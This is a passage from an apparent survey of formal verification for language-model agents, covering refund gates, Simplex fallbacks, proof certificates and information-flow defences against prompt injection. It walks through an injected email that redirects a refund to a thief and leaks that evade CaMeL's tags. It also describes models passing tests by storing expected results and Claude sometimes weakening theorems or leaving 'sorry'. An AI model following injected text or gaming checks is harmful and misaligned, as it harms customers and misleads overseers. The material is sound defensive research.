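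### Enforced, delegated and broken rules

A real shop has many rules, and its software may enforce some and leave others to the model. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) gives a precise way to tell which rules the software enforces. FCP, short for Formal Context Protocol, represents the surrounding system as a circuit. The model's proposal is an input that can take any value at every turn, which has the same effect as havoc.

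Let M be the surrounding system, φ a formal version of the rule, and A the assumptions about everything else, such as the customer's behaviour. Let C be the condition that the model's own proposal obeys the rule, meaning that φ would hold this turn if the software passed the proposal through unchanged. Writing M ⊨ ψ for "every run of M satisfies ψ", a rule is

- enforced if M ⊨ (A ⇒ φ)
- delegated if it is not enforced, but M ⊨ (A ∧ C ⇒ φ)
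- broken otherwise

With the gate in place, the shop's refund limit is enforced. If a programmer removes the comparison with the payment, the limit becomes delegated and holds only until the model first proposes too much. If a bug makes the software send every payment twice, the limit is broken, because the customer will receive $60 even when the model correctly proposes the last $30 for order A-1042.

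Shashank tested the definitions on a returns assistant for an online store, with seven tools, a "Talk to a human" button and eleven rules, nine of them checkable. The study compared ten versions of the surrounding system. One was a guarded kernel, 91 lines of Python, that serves as the gate. Another was a plain loop that carries out whatever the model proposes. The other eight were copies of the kernel, each with a bug planted in one line.

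The kernel enforced eight of the nine checkable rules for every possible model output. It broke the ninth because the rules contradict each other. A customer who presses the button must go to a human at once, but the assistant must also ask whether the customer needs anything else before it ends the conversation. The plain loop left all nine rules to the model, and the first attack the solver found against it was a $406 refund in the first turn.

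Six of the eight planted bugs turned an enforced rule into a delegated one. In one, the kernel takes the order total from any order the assistant has looked up, even if that isn't the order being refunded. A refund on a lamp could then pass because the total came from an order for a sofa. As long as the model proposes correct refunds, this kernel behaves exactly like the correct one.

Ordinary testing with a well-behaved model would therefore miss these six bugs. Shashank had three Claude models play the assistant in six scenarios, 18 runs in all, and the correct kernel never had to block a proposal. All three models also ignored a planted note saying that a refund was already approved and needed no confirmation. The kernel's refusals made a difference when Shashank replayed the solver's nine attacks. The plain loop carried out all nine, while the kernel carried out only the one against the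 contradictory rule.

The study covers one small agent, and its author planted the bugs. The solver analysed circuits translated from the Python code rather than the code itself. Shashank checked each circuit against the code on 6,000 random turns but did not prove them equivalent.

In the 18 runs, the kernel made a difference in one situation. When a customer failed an identity check twice, the rules required a handoff to a human. All three models explained the failure to the customer but didn't propose the handoff, so the kernel made the handoff.

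### Which rules a gate can enforce

The kernel did more than a traditional reference monitor when it made the handoff. Such a monitor watches each step of a program and halts the program before a forbidden step. Schneider's classic paper *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The monitor observes a single run, so it can enforce only rules that a single run can satisfy or violate. That excludes the rule that nothing in a customer's message can change the bank account for a refund, because checking it requires comparing two runs. The monitor also can't allow a run that is unacceptable so far on the expectation that later steps will correct it, because the program might stop before those steps. Finally, the monitor has to act at some particular moment, so every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps. Rules that meet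 all three requirements are safety properties.

Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't ensure delivery because the seller may do nothing.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "No request waits longer than a minute" is a safety property, since a log of the first 61 seconds can show a violation. But a monitor can't enforce it, because time keeps passing even if the monitor halts the program. If the limit were a number of program steps instead, the monitor could halt the program before it exceeded the limit. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's setting and distinguish the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

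Unlike Schneider's monitor, a gate for a language model usually refuses one action and lets the agent continue. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the result to this case, where many actions, such as payments, can't be undone. Ray requires the gate to prevent every violation and never interfere with a run that obeys the rule. Such a gate can enforce exactly the safety properties whose violations it can recognise with its memory and tests.

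One of Ray's examples is a cap on the money an assistant may transfer to each recipient per day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and permits a transfer of v only if the total plus v is within the cap, which is the same test as in the refund gate. Refusing a transfer can never violate the cap, so the gate can safely refuse when it is unclear whether a transfer is allowed. The result also assumes that the gate can correctly check whether an action follows the rule. Checking a cap needs only arithmetic, but a rule against emailing personal information needs something to recognise that information, and Ray treats this recognition as a fallible judgement with its own error rate.

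Ray's example of an unenforceable rule is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to permit or refuse it immediately. If it permits the payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. If it refuses, it may have blocked a run in which the confirmation would have followed.

A more powerful monitor could hold back the payment until the confirmation arrives, then release both. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes such monitors, called edit automata, which can insert, suppress and replace actions and so enforce some liveness properties. The forced handoff in Shashank's kernel was one such insertion, and it worked because the kernel could make it without any input from the model.

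An untrusted oracle may also never propose anything useful. If the model returns Reply("One moment, please") at every turn, a customer who is owed a refund never gets one. A gate that can only refuse proposals cannot make the model propose the refund.

A limit on the number of steps ensures that the agent stops, but it may stop without giving the customer a refund. PocketFlow's loop has such a limit, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) seeks proofs that agents terminate, along with spending limits fixed before a run begins.

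### A verified fallback

To guarantee that the work gets done, the surrounding system needs a component that can do it without the model. Control engineers have a design for this called Simplex. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea using a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and bubble sort, which is slow but simple enough to prove correct.

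The fast program runs first. It can rearrange the list only through a small verified component, which doesn't let it add, remove or change any item. When it finishes, the same component checks in one pass that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a human could replace that program. Because the system falls back on bubble sort, it always returns a sorted list, whereas a gate that only rejects bad outputs would sometimes return nothing.

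Flying an aircraft is harder, because there is often no way to test whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still bring the aircraft back under control after the command. If it could, the system carries out the command, even if the command is wrong. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle.

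The shop can use this idea to guarantee that every refund request gets a decision. Its fallback could be an ordinary program that takes an order number from a web form and checks whether the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel. The program then either refuses the request or refunds the returned items, up to the amount left on the order. Let F be the set of states from which this program, running alone, reaches a decision within k steps. The gate permits a proposal from the model only if the resulting state is in F. If the model has not settled the request after n turns, the fallback takes over. Each call to the model has a time limit in case the model never answers.

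The proof again uses induction. The request starts in F, a permitted action keeps it there, and a refused action changes nothing, so the request never leaves F. The fallback therefore needs at most k steps whenever it takes over, and every request gets a decision after at most n turns of the model and k steps of the fallback. The shop has replaced a liveness property that depended on the model with a safety property, "never leave F", and a proof about an ordinary program.

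Sha lists three things to verify in such a system. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one, the simple one must be able to run in time, and it must work correctly despite those faults. In the shop, the model must not be able to change the fallback's code or the timer, and a flood of other requests must not keep the fallback from running.

The first drawback is that the guarantee is only as good as the fallback. If a customer's lamp arrived broken and they threw away the pieces, the warehouse has no parcel to scan. The model might have proposed a refund in this case, but the fallback will refuse it. Even a fallback that refused everybody would give every request a decision. *Using simplicity to control complexity*, a set of slides about Simplex, describes the same tradeoff for controllers, where the simple controller gives up performance for stability and simplicity.

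The other drawback is that even a model that works perfectly can act only where the fallback could take over. Suppose the shop wants its assistant to handle exchanges by sending out a new lamp before the old one comes back. If the fallback can't finish or cancel an exchange, the request leaves F as soon as the new lamp ships. The gate then has to refuse every exchange, including those the model would have handled well, until somebody extends the fallback and redoes its proof.

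F can also be hard to determine. A programmer can list the states for a refund form, but for a physical system the region from which the fallback can recover may have a complicated shape. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this difficulty constrains any safe rule for switching between controllers. If engineers underestimate the region, the system switches to the fallback too often, and if they overestimate it, the guarantee fails.

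Several recent projects apply Simplex to learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for machines with learned controllers, because realistic systems still can't be completely verified. In *GURU* (2026), a design for mission-critical engineering and operations, learned agents make proposals, validated solvers and similar algorithms serve as the fallback, and a rules engine chooses between the proposals and the fallback.

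*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether such methods can be adapted to language model agents, because these agents fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols instead of hardware faults or explicit logic errors. But the proof already allows for every output, so the cause of a failure doesn't affect it. Finding a fallback is the harder problem. Boeing had the control laws of an older aircraft, and a shop can use a web form, but no simple verified program can take over from an agent that rewrites a large program or drafts a contract. The fallback can then only stop the work or pass it to a person.

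## Accepting an answer because it can be checked

The refund gate can decide without the model's help, because the shop's records contain everything the gate compares. Other questions are too hard for simple software to answer. For these, the surrounding system can ask the model for an answer and a certificate, which is evidence that a small program, called the checker, can use to confirm the answer.

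Suppose a customer returns part of a 40-item order and asks for an $87 refund. There are about a trillion possible combinations of items, and the model has to find one whose prices add up to $87. It proposes a list of five items, which serves as the certificate. The checker confirms that every item belongs to the order, that no item appears twice, and that the prices add up to $87. This takes a few steps of arithmetic, however long the model searched.

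A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. Writing x for the question, y for the answer and c for the certificate, soundness means

check(x, y, c) = true ⇒ y is a right answer to x, for all x, y and c

Apart from the certificate, this is the theorem that Tristan and Leroy proved for their compiler validator. The theorem covers every answer and every certificate, so one proof works for all models. Even a checker this small needs the proof, because if the programmer forgot to look for repeated items, the checker would accept a list that names a single $29 lamp three times.

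Completeness is how often the system ends up with a correct answer that the checker accepts. This depends on the model, so people can only measure it on sample problems, and the result may not carry over to next year's orders or to another model. The checker can also lower completeness. If it allows at most ten items on a list, it will reject a correct list of twelve.

Neither kind of failure lets a wrong answer through. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing formal proofs one of the best uses of language models.

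Some answers have no short certificate as simple as a list of items. If the model replies that no combination of items costs $87, no list can confirm it, and trying all trillion combinations would take too long for a quick check. A formal proof might still be short. For example, if every price is an even number of dollars, no combination can add up to an odd total. A formal proof can serve as a certificate for any provable claim that is stated precisely, and the same checker works for all such proofs.

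### Proofs by interaction

A certificate can also be a conversation. Suppose a person who can't tell red from green holds two balls, and a friend claims that the balls have different colours. The person hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

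Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, in which the prover makes the claim and the verifier asks the questions. Soundness now allows a small chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, but the limit on that chance holds for every prover, however clever.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply this idea to trained models. They fix a verifier V and require two properties:

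- Soundness: for every question x, every wrong answer y and every prover, V accepts y with probability at most s.
- Self-proving: for a question x drawn from a distribution μ, the model gives a right answer and convinces V of it with probability at least β.

The number s is a property of the verifier and holds even for the worst question and the worst model, whereas β is one model's average over one source of questions. A model with a high β may therefore still fail on unusual questions.

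Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 84 and 30 it is 6, and the proof consists of two further numbers, −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

A model asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 can be required to also give integers x and y such that 84x + 30y equals its answer. For the answer 6, it could give x = −1 and y = 3, since 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. An answer of 12 would fail because 12 doesn't divide 30. An answer of 3 would fail because 84x + 30y is always a multiple of 6, so no integers x and y could make it equal 3.

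Amit and colleagues trained a small model on examples of accepted proofs. It gave the right divisor almost 99% of the time but proved it only about 60% of the time, so a system that acts only on proved answers would have rejected more than a third of the model's right answers. Rewarding the model whenever the verifier accepted raised the proof rate to nearly 80%, and training on the intermediate steps of the calculation raised it above 95%.

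Some later work replaces the fixed verifier with a trained one, to cover questions with no formal definition of a right answer. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a small model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, while a larger model learned to write both honest solutions and convincing wrong ones. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, compare several protocols of this type and test them on graph problems and on checking code. A trained verifier may become harder to fool, but people again have to measure its soundness, because no theorem rules out a wrong answer that convinces it.

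The best-known results of 2026 came from a simpler arrangement, in which the model sends one finished proof and the kernel of a proof assistant accepts or rejects it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published only Lean code, because versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code was about 17 million lines long. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

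For this, people had to read only the theorem's statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms that the proof used, rather than the 17 million lines.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, which takes complex numbers as inputs. Mathlib's statement amounts to this:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The condition s ≠ 1 looks odd to a mathematician because the zeta function has no value at 1. But Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes 1 explicitly.

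A reader of this line also has to know how ζ is defined in Lean. Mathlib already contained the definition, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. Since the statement predates the proof by more than a year, nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

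Other theorems require much more reading. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, describes a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed just to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. A sound checker is little help if people don't know what it has confirmed, because a formal statement can differ from what they meant.

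Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof, and ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which lets an unfinished proof compile. Any theorem that depends on "sorry" has an extra entry in its list of axioms, so a reader can detect a gap anywhere in 17 million lines by checking one short list. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's five main theorems, which include a more general form of the hypothesis, depend only on the three standard axioms.

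Reading the statement inside Alpöge's own code would have been risky, because something elsewhere in such a large library might change what its words mean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers instead wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. They then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly.

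Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, a plain data file that can't run any program hidden in the source. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers then accepted the export. One of these, nanoda, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the five theorems depend on. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that using several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. Breitner also wrote one of the two checkers that come with a formal proof of their own soundness.

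On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a new version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Its five theorem statements are identical to Alpöge's, so people who had already read those didn't need to read new ones. Rubinstein's team compiled the short version and ran six kernels on it, and all six accepted it the next day.

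Understanding the proof is taking longer than confirming it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, doesn't fully prove any of them, and takes some inputs from the Lean code. The checks establish that the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to know why, or to use the method elsewhere, still has to work through the argument.

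The success also doesn't provide a completeness figure for Claude, because Alpöge guided it for months and we don't know how many other problems the same effort would have failed to solve. An earlier project better shows how these attempts fail. When Anthropic set teams of Claude agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, several early attempts broke down because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The project succeeded after the agents moved to a platform that mapped which statements depended on which. About 7% of the substantial lines in the final proof came from the failed attempts. Lean could check these lines like any others, so their origin didn't affect the result.

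### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The same division of labour works for claims about programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs, produced with the company Theorem, about 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

The team needed a precise requirement for each library, and took it from existing fuzz tests, which feed large numbers of generated inputs to a library and check for crashes. Every fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes a string of bytes to the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the project automatically turned these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input under 64 megabytes makes the program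 crash. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, ten times as many as the original Riemann proof. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody could review this much by hand, but a sound checker makes manual review unnecessary.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. If some input crashes a program, then "this program never crashes" is false, and a sound checker will reject every attempted proof. The bug has to be fixed before the proof can succeed, and in some cases Claude patched the library and proved the repaired version.

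EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do. The proof may not apply if an application calls a function that no test reaches, or calls the tested functions in a different order. The test programs are single-threaded, so the proofs don't cover errors that occur only when several parts of a program run at once.

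The proofs also concern code compiled for RISC-V processors, running on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. Most servers and phones use other processors, so they run different compiled code. The property proved is only that the program exits without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. A library that unpacks compressed files could satisfy it and still return the wrong contents every time.

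Proving more gives people more to read. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, for instance that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Their 6.5 million lines of checked proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. That is about 250 lines of proof for every trusted line, a good ratio, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully.

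### Checking each output or proving the generator

For some tasks, a model can write an ordinary program that produces the answers. If that program is proved correct, there is no need to check each answer. The shop could have a model write a program that finds the returned items, then either prove that the program always produces a correct list or check every list it produces.

Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, used both methods in Axon, a compiler for a simple language. Claude wrote Axon in Lean in 34 days under one person's supervision. Claude proved that the basic translation from source program to machine instructions is correct, but did not prove the optimisations, which make the result faster. Instead, each optimisation returns a changed program with a certificate that the change preserves the program's behaviour, and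 a checker that has been proved correct examines the certificate.

Because of how Axon defines its optimisations, Lean can't reason about their code. The proofs therefore cover every value of an optimisation's return type, just as the refund proof covers every Action. Rinard never read the optimisation code.

One early optimisation wrongly assumed that if a loop sets a variable to a constant, the variable has that value throughout the loop. When a loop set the same variable to two different constants, the checker rejected the certificate, but it could accept the change for loops where the assumption held. Axon could therefore use the faulty optimisation safely, which would have been impossible if it had needed a proof that the optimisation was always right.

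When the checker rejects an optimisation, Axon discards it and continues with the unoptimised program. This is a verified fallback, like Sha's bubble sort, and it let Claude prove that Axon produces machine instructions for every well-formed program. Axon therefore doesn't have the flaw of the useless compiler Leroy describes, which rejects every program.

The checker has about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof, while all the optimisations together have only about 1,350 lines. Proving the checker was still worthwhile because the optimisations changed often. For example, Claude suggested a new way to assign values to the processor's registers and wrote the change within minutes. The change needed no new proof, and it made some programs run up to 1.85 times as fast.

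In a follow-up experiment, Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, had Claude build three optimisations in both ways. The working times were:

| Optimisation | With a checker | With a full proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove code that can never run | 18 minutes | 5 hours 58 minutes |
| Also remove assignments that nothing reads | 1 hour 5 minutes | 8 hours 11 minutes |
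| Replace variables with known constants | 1 hour 10 minutes | 9 hours 40 minutes |

The full proofs took between 8 and 20 times as long as the checked versions, not counting the improvements to the checker that the work required. Including those improvements lowers the ratio to about 4. The lower ratio is the fairer comparison for a team building its first few optimisations, while the higher one better describes adding more once the checker is finished. Claude wrote the checked versions first, so it may have learned things that made the proofs easier.

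A check takes time whenever the compiler runs, whereas a proved optimisation needs no further check. On the smallest test programs, the proved version of the constant optimisation was faster overall. On the largest one, it took about 4.1 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for the unproved version and its check, because Claude had chosen slower methods that were easier to prove correct. Rinard recommends full proofs for simple parts that rarely change, and checkers for parts that, like a language model, are complicated or change often.

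Rinard also found that when a proof became difficult, Claude sometimes weakened the theorem, added assumptions or left a "sorry" in place. A kernel will accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem, so the person in charge has to compare the final statement with the intended one, as the Lean volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Checkers that accept some wrong answers

Most software has no formal specification, so developers usually check a model's program by running tests. A test suite is an unsound checker, because a wrong program can pass every test. How much this matters depends on how often the model is right.

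Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, and f the share of its wrong answers that pass. If all right answers pass, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to 10,000 answers and a test suite with f = 1%:

| p | Right answers | Wrong answers that pass | Accepted answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
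| 5% | 500 | 95 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 100 | 9% |

The test suite is equally strict in every row. It works well on tasks the model usually gets right, but on the hardest tasks most of the answers it accepts are wrong. A sound checker never accepts a wrong answer, so f is 0 and the share of accepted answers that are correct is 100% for any p above zero. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is usable with such a checker, though slow.

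Letting the model retry until an answer passes doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are right. If the attempts are independent, the first accepted answer is as likely to be right as any other accepted answer. Retrying is worse when no right answer exists. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers (f = 1%), the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 wrong answers is 63%. A sound checker would reject all 100, as Rocq had to do with the libraries that could crash.

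The value of f also depends on the model. Suppose the shop uses 20 sample orders to test a program that calculates refunds. A programmer's honest mistake will usually give a wrong result on at least one of them. But a program that stores the 20 expected results and returns zero for every other order passes all the tests. Hardly anybody writes such a program by accident, so f may be only 1% for a model that is simply trying to solve the task.

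Training a model to pass the tests changes this, because the stored results earn the same reward as a correct program. In the row with p = 5%, 500 of 10,000 answers are right, 95 are wrong but pass, and 9,405 fail. If training removes the failures and leaves the other two groups in proportion, the model will be right 84% of the time, up from 5%. But all its remaining wrong answers will pass, so f will rise from 1% to 100% and the tests will no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

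In practice, training will change the proportions. If storing the expected results is easier to learn than calculating refunds correctly, training will make it more common, and the share of accepted answers that are right will fall below 84%. The danger is greatest on hard tasks, such as the one in the last row of the table, where training initially rewards about ten wrong answers for every right one.

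The shop can make cheating harder by testing each program on orders the model has never seen. This catches programs that rely on stored results, but it can miss mistakes that appear only in rare orders, and nobody has proved a limit on how many wrong programs will pass.

An interactive proof does have such a limit. In the two-ball example, f is about one in a million after 20 rounds, and training can't raise it as long as the coin flips stay hidden from the prover. With f that low, even if a model is right only 0.1% of the time, 99.9% of its accepted answers are right.

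## Proving that untrusted text cannot steer an action

In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in text that a model reads as part of its work, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, attribute this to models reading trusted and untrusted text as one continuous sequence, with nothing that reliably separates the two.

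Suppose a clerk at the shop uses the assistant to handle customers' emails. Some customers have closed the account they paid from, so the shop adds a third field to its refund action for the account that receives the money. For order A-1042, the clerk types "Refund what is left, as the customer's email asks." The email contains an account number, and the model proposes a $30 refund to that account. The gate permits the refund, since 50 + 30 = 80.

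If a thief who knew the order number wrote that email, the shop has just paid the thief. Had the clerk typed the same account number after a phone call with the customer, the proposal would have been identical and the refund correct. The two cases differ only in what influenced the action, so only a comparison of two runs with different emails can separate them. (The shop could insist on the account it has on file, which is a rule on single actions, but then nobody with a closed account would get a refund.)

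### Labels

Software can track influence by attaching labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. *SPA* (2026) explains that integrity rules keep untrusted data from influencing actions that need trusted inputs, while confidentiality rules keep sensitive data from reaching people who aren't allowed to see it.

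A result takes the most restrictive label among its inputs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U, where ⊔ combines two labels. Labels can also be finer. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), one document is open to users A, B and C and another to B, C and D, so only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

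Software usually can't tell which part of a model's input led to which part of its answer. The cautious rule therefore gives the answer the combined label of everything the model has read. In the shop, the clerk's instruction and the payment records carry T and the email carries U, so any account number the model proposes after reading all three carries U. If the gate requires a T on the account field, it refuses the refund. Somebody has to assign the initial labels to the instruction, records and email, and the proofs take those labels as given.

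Labels thus make it possible to check a property of two runs by examining only one. This works only if the labels track every influence, which the proofs in this section must establish.

### Noninterference and endorsement

Noninterference is the property that changing one class of inputs cannot change one class of outputs. Let t be the trusted inputs, u the untrusted ones, and out(t, u) the part of the system's behaviour that ought to depend only on trusted inputs, here the account that receives the refund. The property is

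out(t, u) = out(t, u′) for all t, u and u′

The equation means that if the clerk's instruction and the records are the same, any two emails lead to the same account. The same equation expresses confidentiality if u stands for the secret inputs and out for what an outsider can see.

The refund proof let the model return any value at every call. A proof that compares two runs can't allow this, because the model might pick one account in the first run and another in the second even if the email had no influence. The proof has to use the same model in both runs, but that model can still be anything. Costa and colleagues treat the model as a function that always gives the same answer to the same input. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives both runs the same random seed.

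Strict noninterference would also rule out the clerk's request, because the clerk wants the email to determine the account. Systems therefore need endorsement, which is a deliberate and recorded decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. The clerk might phone the customer, confirm the account number and press a button that changes its label from U to T. A different email could still lead to a different account, but only if the clerk confirmed that account too.

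Dongol proposes another way to relax noninterference, for leaks of private data. An assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting violates noninterference, even though its owner wants it to do this, because what an outsider receives depends on private data. Dongol compares the assistant with a reference version that follows the same plan under the same gate, but with a model that never obeys untrusted text. The assistant is relatively secure if an attacker can't use an injection to learn anything the reference version wouldn't reveal.

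A simple defence meets this standard. When the assistant first reads untrusted text, the gate permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Dongol proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that this works for every plan, provided each injection makes a single call and neither secrets nor the gate's responses affect when the model obeys. The proof covers leaks but not harmful actions such as paying a thief. The defence also prevents the assistant from using the withdrawn tools for legitimate work.

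### Keeping the email away from the planner

Under the cautious label rule, one email taints everything the model proposes afterwards. In 2023 Simon Willison suggested splitting the work between two models to avoid this. A planning model receives only trusted text and chooses the actions. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values, but has no tools.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, develops this idea. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. For the clerk's request, the program might be:

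```
account := ask_reader(email, "Which account should get the refund?")
amount := amount_left("A-1042")
refund("A-1042", amount, account)
```

The planning model wrote these three lines before anything read the email, so no email can add a fourth. The email can still change the value of `account`. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL deals with this by tagging every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool checks the tags on the arguments. The shop's refund policy would block the call because the account number came from an email.

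CaMeL's policies can be as detailed as their writers like, but *SPA* points out that this makes the guarantee depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete, instead of on one rule for the whole system.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, uses labels throughout and is more selective about what it hides. It shows a tool's result to the planning model unless the result would make the conversation's label more restrictive. In that case, it stores the result in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it.

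FIDES also accounts for how much information a value can carry. If constrained decoding forces the quarantined model to answer yes or no, the untrusted text can convey at most one bit. A policy may accept such a value where it would refuse free text. For example, the shop could safely let an email decide whether a refund goes to the account on file or becomes store credit, since a thief gains nothing from either. It could not safely let the email supply an account number, because that number could be the thief's.

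FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading text with planted instructions. With its policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simple labelled agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a confidentiality property weaker than noninterference. It covers data that passes directly from a secret to a public place, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices, such as the order in which it calls its tools. They judged full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read a secret.

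### Influence through a step that never runs

Tallam and Miller (2025) noted in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL had no noninterference proof. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) showed why this matters in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, where they found flows that CaMeL's tags miss.

Suppose a program sets a public flag to 0 and changes it to 1 only if some secret condition holds. If it does, the tracker marks the flag as secret. If the condition fails, no assignment runs, so the flag stays public even though its value now reveals that the condition failed. A second conditional can test this flag and copy the answer into another variable, which is then labeled public whether or not the condition held. Researchers have known about such implicit flows since the 1970s. A tracker that only monitors the steps a program takes can't catch them, because the steps the program skips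 also reveal information.

Garby and colleagues found another weakness outside the interpreter. When CaMeL's policy blocks a program, an ordinary loop prompts the planning model to try again, and nothing tracks what this loop reveals. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may leak one bit. Leaking one bit is usually tolerable, but repeated attempts can leak the whole secret.

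### A theorem about every program in a language

Garby and colleagues created LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. The proof assistant Lean has checked its security theorems. A program in LLMbda can send a message to a model, receive a reply, run the reply as code, copy a conversation or clear it. Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation. If a program chooses between two branches by looking at a secret, the result is secret whichever branch runs. The interpreter also stops the program if it tries to add a message to a public conversation inside such a branch.

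A programmer can then separate a planning model from a quarantined one by writing a program that copies the conversation, clears the copy, has the model read the email there, and returns a labelled value. Costa and colleagues' proofs cover a fixed kind of agent loop, whereas Garby and colleagues' theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The theorem needs no assumption about what model-written code does, because that code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it.

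The theorem compares the probabilities of possible outcomes rather than individual runs, because a model samples its answers. The same email can lead to a card refund in one run and store credit in the next. The theorem holds for any model whose probabilities depend only on the conversation so far. A supplier's service that used information from one conversation in another would break this assumption.

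The theorem is also termination-insensitive, which means it allows hidden inputs to affect whether a program finishes. It must allow this because the interpreter sometimes stops a program to prevent a leak, and the stop itself can reveal something about those inputs.

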